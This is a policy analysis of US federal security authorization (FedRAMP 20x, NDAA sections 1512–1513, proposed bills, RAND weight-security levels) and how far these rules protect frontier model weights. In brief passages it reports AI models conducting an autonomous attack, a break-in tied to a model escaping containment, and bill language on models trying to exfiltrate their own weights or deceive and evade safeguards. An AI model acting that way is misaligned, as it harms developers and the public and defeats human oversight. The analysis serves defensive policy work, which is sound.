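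The Defense Department set department-wide criteria for continuous authorization in 2024. To qualify, a team must continuously monitor its controls, actively defend the system against attacks and use DevSecOps. Carroll points out that none of this makes the first ATO easier to get. Claims of an "ATO in a day" come from programs that had already built the tools and won an official's trust.

Continuous authorization would suit some parts of the benefits agency's system. Its engineers could automatically test each change to the tools that search files and update claims. But the vendor trains the model elsewhere and releases it through its own process, so the agency's ATO would cover the software around the model but not how the vendor produced the weights. The agency could test each new model before using it if the vendor gave notice and the agency had decided what counts as a pass.

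In September 2025 the department announced a wider reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Earlier that year, Arrington had said she was "blowing up the RMF". The construct's ten principles include automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and reciprocity. Carroll says it addresses more problems than any earlier reform, though it is too new to judge the results. She expects it to work best for applications that run in an approved cloud and fit the department's shared services. A drone swarm that runs its own models in the field, or a new vendor whose product was not built to government standards, may gain much less.

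The UK Ministry of Defence went further in 2023, when it began replacing accreditation, its nearest equivalent to an ATO, with a policy called Secure by Design. Each program's delivery team and the senior person in charge are responsible for its cybersecurity throughout its life, instead of presenting a finished system to an accreditor. US agencies could adopt the same early and continuing security work, but they could not drop the ATO while Circular A-130 requires the RMF.

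### FedRAMP's new rules

FedRAMP has published more figures on its own delays than Carroll could find for the military. FedRAMP (2025) reports that in October 2024 its final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and only a little more than 350 had completed the process in 13 years. A software trade group had complained that approving a significant change could take another 4 to 12 months.

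By September 2025 FedRAMP had eliminated the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. It did this partly by moving nearly all its staff to the task and partly by leaving more of the judgment to agencies. Reviewers stopped trying to remove every risk and concentrated on whether agencies had the information to make their own decisions.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 extend this approach to the whole program. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced them in June and opened 20x, which had been a pilot, to all cloud providers.

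**Security decision records** replace system security plans, which describe what a provider intends to do. Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), the provider must instead explain how it follows each applicable rule, or why it does not and what risk this creates for customers. It must also verify that its approach is appropriate and validate that it works, and an independent assessor does the same. The provider supplies the record in prose and in JSON, a format that software can process.

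**Key Security Indicators** are the outcomes that a 20x provider has to demonstrate, usually with measurements. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review how effective its staff training is, including special training for developers and people in high-risk jobs. FedRAMP links this indicator to a list of controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so the new system still builds on that catalogue.

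A Class B provider must summarize each measurement for the past 30 days and, where it has the data, for up to a year. A Class C provider must also include the daily figures. The daily figures could show, for example, that access logging failed for two weeks in March, which an assessor visiting in June might miss. Human review continues, and from January 2027 an annual independent assessment must cover every indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

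**Quarterly reports** keep agencies informed between assessments. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm DWT, each report must list incidents, accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and the agencies that use the service directly. It must also include updated advice on using the service securely. Providers must report serious incidents before the next quarterly report. The old rules gave them one hour to report any incident. The new deadlines range from 15 minutes for the more severe incidents in a Class D service to one business day for the mildest in Class A or B.

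Accepted-weakness lists replace plans for fixing open weaknesses by set dates. FedRAMP dropped those plans because providers mostly used them to tolerate weaknesses for a long time. The new lists at least make this more explicit.

Providers can also update their services more freely. They can make most changes without advance approval, although the rules require notice for some.

| Date | What changes |
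|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | The Consolidated Rules take effect, and new 20x certifications must follow them |
| 31 August 2026 | 20x opens to applications for Classes B and C |
| 1 January 2027 | Enforcement begins, including for existing Rev5 services |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 certifications |
| 1 August 2027 | Rev5 providers must maintain a security decision record, with a grace period until their next independent assessment |
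| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date |

FedRAMP tested the indicators in two pilots before writing the rules. In the first, for low-impact services, it received 26 complete packages between May and August 2025 and had reviewed 13 by the end of September. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded that the indicators could replace yearly manual assessments, although the submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". The second pilot, for moderate-impact services, drew 14 qualifying submissions and produced its first authorizations on 6 March 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026). The pilots showed that companies can produce the evidence and that reviewers can process it quickly, but FedRAMP has not shown that services certified this way suffer fewer breaches.

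### The priority lane for conversational AI

AI companies had strong reasons to want faster approval. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reached agencies mainly through partners that already had approved clouds, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* reported that Anthropic's head of global affairs complained of submissions disappearing into an "unknown black box". An Oracle executive described a permanent lag, because his company kept adding AI services to its commercial cloud while earlier ones waited for review.

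In August 2025 FedRAMP created a priority lane for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. To enter it, a service had to meet all five criteria set out by FedRAMP (2025):

- It has business features such as single sign-on, role-based access and usage analytics.
- It keeps customers' data separate, and anything a model learns from that data stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
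- At least five major agencies want it, or the federal Chief Information Officers Council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through the General Services Administration's (GSA) main purchasing schedule.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The criteria protect customers' data and favor products that agencies want. They don't cover how the company protects its weights or how the model responds to prompt injection.

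*GSA & FedRAMP Accelerate AI Cloud Services Authorization* (Jamison, 2026) quotes GSA's deputy administrator at the time promising that 20x would cut approval "from months to a few weeks". The first service on the priority list, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, took longer. OpenAI planned to complete the low-level authorization by early November 2025, but the FedRAMP Marketplace dates the service's certified status from 9 January 2026, nearly five months after the priority lane opened. A government shutdown accounted for six weeks of that time. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level, now Class C, on 27 April, a little over eight months after the lane opened. This was much slower than a few weeks but faster than the one to two years that FedRAMP's final authorizations had been taking.

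Other AI services have since earned 20x certifications, though not necessarily through the lane. Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certification, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification under the new rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). Perplexity's listing is dated 28 October 2026, 58 days after FedRAMP opened Class C to applications. That excludes the time the company spent preparing. By early November, providers including Anthropic had started the process for nearly 100 products.

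Certification does not end the wait, because each agency still needs its own ATO. ChatGPT's Marketplace listing showed one agency authorization and Perplexity's showed three. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but Will quotes it admitting that it lacks the data to show this. If Carroll is right that the longest delays come from finding an official and learning what that official wants, faster certification removes only part of the delay.

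The approved product can also lag behind the commercial one. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists Chat as the only mode that the government version of ChatGPT supports. OpenAI plans to add more features, including its coding agent Codex, and to notify agencies as it expands the service.

### Whether faster approval measures the right things

Critics can accept all the complaints about delay and still doubt that the new evidence covers AI's greatest risks. Automated measurement works well when there is something definite to count. Software can report each day how many servers lack a patch or how many accounts lack a second sign-in step. Measuring how readily the benefits agency's agent will obey an instruction hidden in a doctor's letter is much harder, because the result depends on which attacks the tester tries and may change when the vendor replaces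 the model.

Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, told FedScoop that its process checks whether protections for federal data are in place, not whether the software works as intended. Separating the two is reasonable for a service that stores files, but it is harder for an agent, because an agent that misunderstands whose instructions to follow may send one claimant's records to another.

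The new rules let providers decide how to demonstrate each indicator. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* describes the program as "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects, and FedRAMP mostly sets no target numbers. It wants providers to compete by offering agencies better evidence. An AI company could publish the results of prompt-injection tests, or it could instead supply a year of excellent figures about its servers. Even if two companies published such tests, they might use different attacks, and an agency would struggle to compare the results.

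Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies in August 2026, weeks after one of them helped to carry out an autonomous attack. Agencies got access through the ChatGPT service that FedRAMP had already approved. Daily figures on patching and encryption would look much the same whichever model the service was running.

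Independent assessors might fill the gap, but according to FedRAMP's account of its second pilot, they too were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) points out that they also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them. FedRAMP has few people to check their work. In September 2025 it called hiring and retaining staff its biggest risk, with nearly ten full-time positions open.

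Reformers can reply that the slow process was no better at assessing models. In Carroll's scenario, an assessor who has never worked with AI gets one to two weeks to examine the drone swarm and asks for documents that cannot exist for a learned model. She reports similar failures with ordinary technology, such as assessors demanding paperwork about physical hardware for a cloud system. More time would not help these assessors if they did not know what to look for.

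A Microsoft case gives this reply some support. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product even though the company had failed for years to explain fully how it protected sensitive data. Repeated requests for documents had not produced assurance. But the case also supports the critics, because the reviewers learned of the problem by asking for an explanation and not receiving one. A program that lets providers choose their own measurements needs reviewers who will notice what is missing.

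Carroll adds that paperwork, such as moving evidence into another official's template, takes up time that engineers could spend securing AI against the new risks. Automation would free that time, though agencies might use it to approve more products instead of examining each one more closely.

FedRAMP could also use its speed to add indicators for AI. It revised the control mappings for its training indicator in October 2026, less than four months after publishing the rules, while NIST's overlays remained unfinished. An indicator for prompt injection could require a vendor to test every new model against a common set of attacks and send the results to agencies immediately. The benefits agency would then learn about a weaker model within days. Even with automated reports, FedRAMP would first have to choose the attacks and decide how many failures are too many, and then keep the attacks up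 to date.

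## The view that frontier AI needs security rules of its own

A FedRAMP indicator for prompt injection would still apply only to the service that a vendor sells to agencies. The benefits agency's vendor trains its models on other machines, where its own staff decide who can access the weights. Someone could copy the weights there, or corrupt the training data, without touching the certified service. Some reformers therefore want the government to set security rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

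*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 study for RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, describes how this gap arises. Agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through clouds the government has already approved, so the developers can serve federal customers without applying the full set of security controls to the systems where they build the models.

Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, and the largest have the money and staff to do it. Several developers have published security frameworks. Mitch and colleagues doubt that these efforts are enough, particularly against hostile states. If a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on people other than the developer. Security also slows development, so a company may skimp on it if it thinks its rivals are doing the same. The published frameworks differ over when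 a model needs more protection and which controls to add, and none is legally binding.

The study concedes that there was little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company harming society at large. How far the government should go therefore depends on how dangerous one expects the models to become. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has since given reformers a better example. It began in OpenAI's test environment, which no agency's ATO covered.

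### Evidence from other industries

Mitch and colleagues looked at industries where the government or a trade body already enforces security, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They count seven such regimes but list eight cases, one of which is FedRAMP. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

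They found that a regime works less well if it lacks a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a means of enforcing it. For years the electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow, until Congress made penalties possible in 2005. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. In the payment card industry, some businesses earned certificates despite serious weaknesses because the scanning tools missed known flaws. Government programs also fall behind, as when the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

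These cases show how security rules fail, but they are weaker evidence about which kind of rules works best. There is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, and Mitch and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about which regime protects best. They rated the options for AI using informed judgment rather than measurement, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

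| Option | Developers covered | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | All that build high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Federal authorization of developers | Those whose models agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

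Mandatory standards would need an act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would sort developers by how much computation they use in training. Those above 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against nation-states, admit inspectors and let government hackers test their systems. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. Under a voluntary approach, companies would choose their own practices, and the government would help with technical standards, intelligence about threats, staff vetting and test attacks.

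The ratings are rough. The study rates the burden of consortium certification as light in one comparison and moderate in another.

### Extending FedRAMP to developers

Federal authorization of developers would build on the system agencies already use. Under SecureAI, the version Mitch and colleagues propose, OMB would extend its 2022 guidance on secure software development to frontier developers, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would require authorization for any AI system bought through a federal contract. FedRAMP would gain an AI office to write the requirements and check compliance. A board of senior technology officials from the main departments that use AI would set policy and approve authorizations. Because none of this needs a new law, it could start sooner than mandatory standards.

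Under this plan, FedRAMP's AI office would first assign the benefits agency's vendor a level (low, moderate or high) based on how agencies use the model and how sensitive their data is. The vendor would then hire an accredited assessor with expertise in AI security and submit a plan showing how it meets the controls for that level. If the office approved, the authorization would last a set period, perhaps two years. During that time the vendor would have to scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents, undergo audits and be reassessed after each major model update. If the vendor left a serious problem unfixed, the office could bar it from new federal work, withdraw the authorization or warn the agencies that use its models.

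NIST would provide the controls once it has written standards for AI security. Until then, the office could use RAND's security levels. Models that handle personal or financial data would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3, while those handling law enforcement or critical infrastructure data would need SL4. For Secret and Top Secret data, the developer would need SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

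The study puts this option between mandatory standards and self-regulation because the government could penalize companies, but only those that want its business. A developer that found the rules too expensive could stop selling to agencies or settle for a lower authorization level, which limits how strict FedRAMP could make the requirements. But companies with no federal customers would bear no cost, and those with less sensitive work would face lighter requirements.

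The benefits agency would gain mainly from having an assessor examine the places where the vendor trains and stores the model. The agency's official would also receive evidence that is hard to demand under FedRAMP's current rules.

The levels still depend on the government's data. A vendor whose only federal customer was the benefits agency would need SL3 at most, even if its weights were as valuable to a thief as those of a company working for the intelligence agencies.

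FedRAMP would also have to change a great deal. Its highest class excludes classified information, so the SL5 tier would extend it beyond what it now covers. The study would have FedRAMP issue an ATO, which only an agency can do under current rules. Unless "major update" were defined narrowly, a developer might never finish one reassessment before releasing its next model. FedRAMP was already struggling to fill its posts in 2025.

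### What Congress required of the Defense Department

Congress has already adopted a version of this approach for military suppliers in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress required the secretary of defense to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address attacks including prompt injection, model tampering and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by studying its answers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. By 31 August 2026, the secretary had to report to the armed services committees on how well current practices work, where the gaps are, and whether the department needs more money or legal powers.

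The other provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers contractors. It requires the secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, and it defines that AI to include the weights, source code, training data and methods used to build it. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI for the department are "covered entities", and the secretary must make them follow the framework by changing the defense purchasing rules or doing something similar.

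Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause to national security or foreign policy. This differs significantly from FIPS 199, which starts from the government's information. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

As worded, though, the section covers only AI that the department has acquired. A developer's newest model, which may be its most valuable, seems to fall outside the definition until the department acquires it. The section also sets no deadline for finishing the framework. It requires only an implementation plan with a timetable, and a progress report to Congress within 180 days.

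Congress required the framework to draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as far as feasible, rather than create an entirely separate set of rules. Under CMMC, defense contractors show that they protect sensitive government information on their own systems. Both CMMC and section 1513 bind companies through their contracts, but section 1513 also protects assets that belong to the contractor. NIST could reasonably see section 1513 as support for its own approach, because the new obligations on developers would still use familiar controls.

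### What the department has done since

No finished framework under section 1513 appears to be public. The department may still have met its deadlines, because the June progress report and the August review both go to Congress, and neither section requires the department to publish its work. A change to the purchasing rules would be much easier for outsiders to see.

Meanwhile, the department has suspended part of the program that the framework is meant to extend. The next phase of CMMC was due to introduce outside checks of contractors' compliance in November 2026, according to Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*. The department stopped it in July after complaints about the burden on small companies. It now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections while a task force reviews the program.

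*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments and that over half supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said she wanted to move away from checks at a single point in time. She also complained that CMMC concentrates on data and ignores the security of contractors' production lines. AI developers have a similar problem, since the machines that train a model may hold no government data.

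Her predecessor Katie Arrington, who had wanted to scrap the RMF, took the opposite side on CMMC. Arrington (2026) argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

The department's priorities may also weaken the framework. The law requires the secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefits of better security. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with a January memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was the greater risk. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they expect that Congress will have to press for a serious comparison of costs and benefits. In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its procurement to bring in the most advanced models quickly. Section 1533 of the same act creates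 a team to assess the department's AI models, but its assessment framework is not due until June 2027.

### Bills on weight theft and dangerous behavior

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a more specific proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), on 2 June 2026. It would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report a "covered incident". The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee the same day, and it remains a proposal.

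The definition begins with the theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them. This includes when a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate such model weights", meaning that it tries, successfully or not, to copy them out of the developer's systems without a person telling it to. The definition also covers a model's attempt to get into a system that holds the weights, and credible evidence that somebody else has tried to steal them.

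A developer would have 72 hours after discovery to report such an incident. The same limit would apply to three other kinds of incident:

- a foreign adversary's attempts to obtain sensitive information about the model, for example through an employee
- a compromise of the software, hardware or data supply chain that could affect the model
- the poisoning or unauthorized alteration of training data, safety filters, saved versions of the model or the system for updating it

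The developer would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior" that it had not already disclosed. Examples include deception, evading safeguards, unauthorized autonomous action, and a large increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified.

A flaw that could let an outsider extract the weights seems to fit both the 72-hour category, which includes "material vulnerabilities" related to theft, and the seven-day category for vulnerabilities in general. The department would have 90 days after enactment to issue guidance, which could settle which deadline applies.

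S. 4656 would cover more of a developer's work than section 1513 does. Its contract clause would apply to any model the contractor develops or trains, so it would cover the theft of unreleased weights. The company would have to report whether anyone had accessed or taken the weights, and the department would have to tell the armed services committees within seven days.

The benefits agency might still hear nothing, because the reports would go to the Defense Department, which could decide whether to share them with other agencies. The reporting rules would make thefts harder to hide, but they set no minimum level of protection for the weights.

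The bill would also add a layer of approval. Before the military could deploy AI for lethal targeting, certain cyber operations or other "high-consequence" uses, an official at the level of under secretary or above would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the AI realistically, documented its limits and set up logs and monitoring. An official at that level ranks well above the usual authorizing official.

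In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would cover companies that have defense AI contracts worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. These companies would have to tell the department how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete. The bill keeps the deadlines of 72 hours and seven days. Its security guidance would be voluntary, so the main obligation would again be to report.

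Both bills apply only to companies with defense contracts. The department signed agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. A developer that lost all its defense work would no longer have to report under such contracts, though its weights would be just as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

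### The defense bill for 2027

The next NDAA could bring some of these ideas into law without a separate vote on each bill. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers were then working on a common text.

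A House subcommittee's draft from May, summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposes two relevant programs. The first would track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, from development through use. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's note, calls it the first of its kind. The second would create a framework for rapidly securing, authorizing and deploying models on the department's shared AI platforms. The subcommittee evidently wants more information about failures as well as faster approval, and the same officials would have to deliver both.

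As the summary describes them, neither program sets protections for a developer's weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Pat Harrigan, comes closer because it calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI.

Outside the defense bill, House members were working on the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face incident. A general law like this could cover developers whether or not they sold to the government.

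### The White House's voluntary approach

For now, the White House relies more on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary arrangements with developers, so it is closest to the self-regulation option in RAND's comparison. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed a center for companies and the government to share information about threats.

Voluntary cooperation can help with problems that companies can't solve alone. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government give developers access to classified intelligence about the groups trying to steal from them, and that the National Security Agency offer to run test attacks on their systems. A company might accept such help more readily from an agency that couldn't fine it for what the testers found.

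But an authorizing official needs evidence to put in the authorization package. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing safety measures with companies in secret, and that lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". Even if the measures are good, the benefits agency's official cannot rely on them without knowing what they are and whether the vendor follows them.

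### The case against separate rules

The most general objection is that strict security takes money and staff time, which could slow American developers while competitors in China face no similar rules. Mitch and colleagues take this seriously and add that companies may treat rules they had no part in writing as a checklist. The government may also lack the expertise to keep the rules current, as the chemical plant guidance suggests. Outcome-based rules, which state what a developer must prevent and leave the method open, would reduce this problem, but they would make compliance harder to judge because a developer cannot easily prove that a capable state could not get in.

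Small companies would find the rules hardest to meet. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already report that defense cybersecurity requirements keep them out of federal contracting, and the department gave this as its reason for suspending part of CMMC. Supporters can reply that only a few companies build frontier models and most of them are rich. The $100 million threshold in the Banks-Gillibrand bill would exempt small contractors. RAND's mandatory option is broader. It would require even developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations to register them and meet baseline standards, which seems hard to justify for rules meant to prevent catastrophic thefts.

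Security rules might drive some vendors out of the federal market, leaving agencies with worse models and the vendors' weights no safer than before. This risk is greatest for rules imposed through contracts, since a company can escape them by giving up the contract. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warns that companies could abandon defense work, but its concern is a proposal to restrict share buybacks and dividends, not AI security. Eight companies accepted the May agreements for classified networks, which suggests that they value the business. However, they did so before the department had published any requirements under section 1513, so the agreements are weak evidence of what security burdens they would accept.

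Duplication is easier to show. Suppose an intruder steals weights and customer data from a company with a $200 million defense contract. If both Senate bills passed, the company could have to report the theft under each, under FedRAMP's incident rules, and, if the data included sensitive military information, under an existing defense contract clause. S. 4656 would explicitly leave other reporting duties in place. Yet the act that created section 1513 also pushes the department to reduce duplicate cybersecurity requirements in its contracts, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* points out. Congress could let one report satisfy all these rules, but it would first have to agree on a common definition of an incident. FedRAMP's current definition does not mention weights.

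## Does approval for government data also protect model weights?

FedRAMP's incident rules don't cover stolen weights, but certification involves much more than incident reporting. An assessor examines the servers that hold the weights used to serve an agency, and the same passwords and encryption protect both those weights and the agency's data. Rules written for the data may therefore also protect the weights. How much they help depends on which copies of the weights are reviewed and how capable a thief the controls can stop.

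### Which copies FedRAMP covers

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to submit for assessment everything "likely to handle federal customer data" and everything likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data.

The copy of the weights used to answer the benefits agency's caseworkers clearly passes this test, because it processes every medical report and someone who altered it could change the summaries. The vendor has to include that copy and the servers that run it in the assessment, and the assessor checks who can access them. Those checks also make theft harder. But the assessor reviews the weights only as a component that could harm the agency's data, and does not have to consider what a thief could do with them elsewhere.

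The vendor also keeps copies of the model for research and testing, and the training cluster stores checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. A thief who takes a late checkpoint gets most of what the finished model can do. None of these copies handles the agency's text, so the vendor could reasonably leave them all out of the authorization. The training cluster is the hardest case, because someone who corrupted the model there could affect the agency's data months later. FedRAMP defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability based on context, which gives the vendor considerable discretion over what to include.

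A vendor with excellent security in its research cluster may describe it in a supplement to the package, but it must mark those systems as separate, and the certification will not cover them. An agency can use its contract to require a provider to protect more than federal customer data. The benefits agency has little reason to pay for this, since a theft of the weights would not expose claimants' data.

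The 2026 rules also made it less likely that agencies will hear about an intruder who targets the weights. DWT notes that providers no longer have to report incidents that involve only a "potential" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose an intruder reaches a server that holds both the weights and the agency's text, and copies only the weights. The potential loss of the text might once have required a report. Now the provider must report the break-in only if it affected the agency's data or was likely to.

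### How FIPS 199 would rate them

An agency that ran a model on its own machines would have to rate the weights as information. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) lists "proprietary" and "contractor sensitive" information as examples of information types. Agencies must apply the standard's definitions of harm in the context of "the overall national interest", and an official could cite that phrase to justify a high rating for a frontier model.

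When the vendor hosts the model, the closest category for its weights is "system information", such as password files and encryption keys. Agencies must protect system information at the level required by the most sensitive user information on the system. On this reading, weights would get moderate protection in a system that processes moderate-impact medical files, but the same weights might get low protection in a system that drafts press releases, even though they would be worth as much to a thief.

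In a footnote to the standard, NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection and could have their own security category. It leaves them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the ratings for information already reflect the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program that anyone can buy, but for a frontier model the worst case may be the theft of the model itself.

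Officials can depart from the formula. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system starts with a low rating for confidentiality because outsiders could learn little from its data. The managers raise the rating to moderate because an attacker could exploit knowledge of how the system works. An agency could apply the same reasoning to a model it runs, but it has no authority to rate the vendor's research cluster, which is not part of the agency's system.

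### RAND's scale of attackers

Security levels SL1 to SL5 come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out what it would take to stop different kinds of thief. The study focuses on weights because they contain the results of expensive work. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who stole a model like it would need only knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and the computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of half a cent or less for about 750 words. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

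Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's architecture but not a terabyte of numbers, and most employees can do their jobs without read access to the full weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and used the experts' answers to estimate how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Each security level corresponds to one of these classes.

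| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor sign-in; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by more than one person |
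| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect data while they process it |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Described below, from a draft standard of 2026 |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND presents the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts agreed much less about what states could do than about what ordinary criminals could. The classes of attacker reflect the money, staff and expertise that an operation needed in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that AI models can now break into a hardened test network unaided, so some attacks may no longer require a large organization.

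RAND's scale gives a rough idea of where government data rules fit, because two of the many protections it lists at SL3 come from the government's rules for contractors. One is compliance with SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and the other is the future use of CMMC's highest level. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, but not foreign intelligence services.

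### What FedRAMP's top class and IL6 leave out

Class D is FedRAMP's highest class and replaces the old High label. The Defense Department's IL6, for Secret information, requires more. An online tool called the *SL5 Control Catalog* lists four layers in IL6: FedRAMP High, the CNSSI 1253 controls for national security systems, an overlay for classified information, and the department's own additions (FedRAMP+). Where two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence.

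Together these layers would stop many of the thefts on RAND's list. They require government-validated encryption, tight control of accounts, and logs. Staff who handle Secret information need clearances, and their organizations must run programs to detect insiders who might steal it. A thief with a stolen password would find it much harder to get into an IL6 system than into an ordinary company network.

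But these protections weaken once the model is running. Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but the accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models) have to decrypt them to use them. Someone who controls the host, the ordinary server around the accelerators, might then read the weights from the accelerators' memory. Some accelerators can block the host's access, a feature called confidential computing. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs are not designed to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip.

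Access rules have a similar weakness, because a researcher with permission to open a file can also copy it. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorized staff use the model through a few simple programs that don't let them export the weights. A standard baseline limits each person's privileges but doesn't require such an interface.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's comparison of common security standards, found gaps in network security too. Security teams usually inspect traffic where it enters or leaves a data center. But during training, an enormous amount of data moves between accelerators inside the building, over connections with no place for an inspection device. Monitoring tools built for offices may not keep up with the volume, and shutting down a cluster to investigate an alarm wastes very expensive computing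 time.

The think tank also found that existing standards give too little guidance on checkpoints. Developers need them to restart a long training run after a fault, and each one is a portable copy of the model. The management network is another weak point. Each server has a built-in controller that lets administrators operate it remotely, and an attacker who takes over these controllers could spread through a whole cluster.

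Accelerators also bring supply-chain problems. SP 800-53 has controls for counterfeit parts and tampering, but few companies make accelerators, so a buyer can't easily insist on better security. Thiergart and colleagues add that manufacturers have to design the missing protections into a chip years before anyone can buy it.

The think tank's study covers only data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models, so it does not show how well a shared cloud protects a finished model. It recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for AI. That recommendation supports NIST's view that the catalogue is worth keeping, although NIST's AI overlays start from the moderate baseline.

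### The SL5 standard
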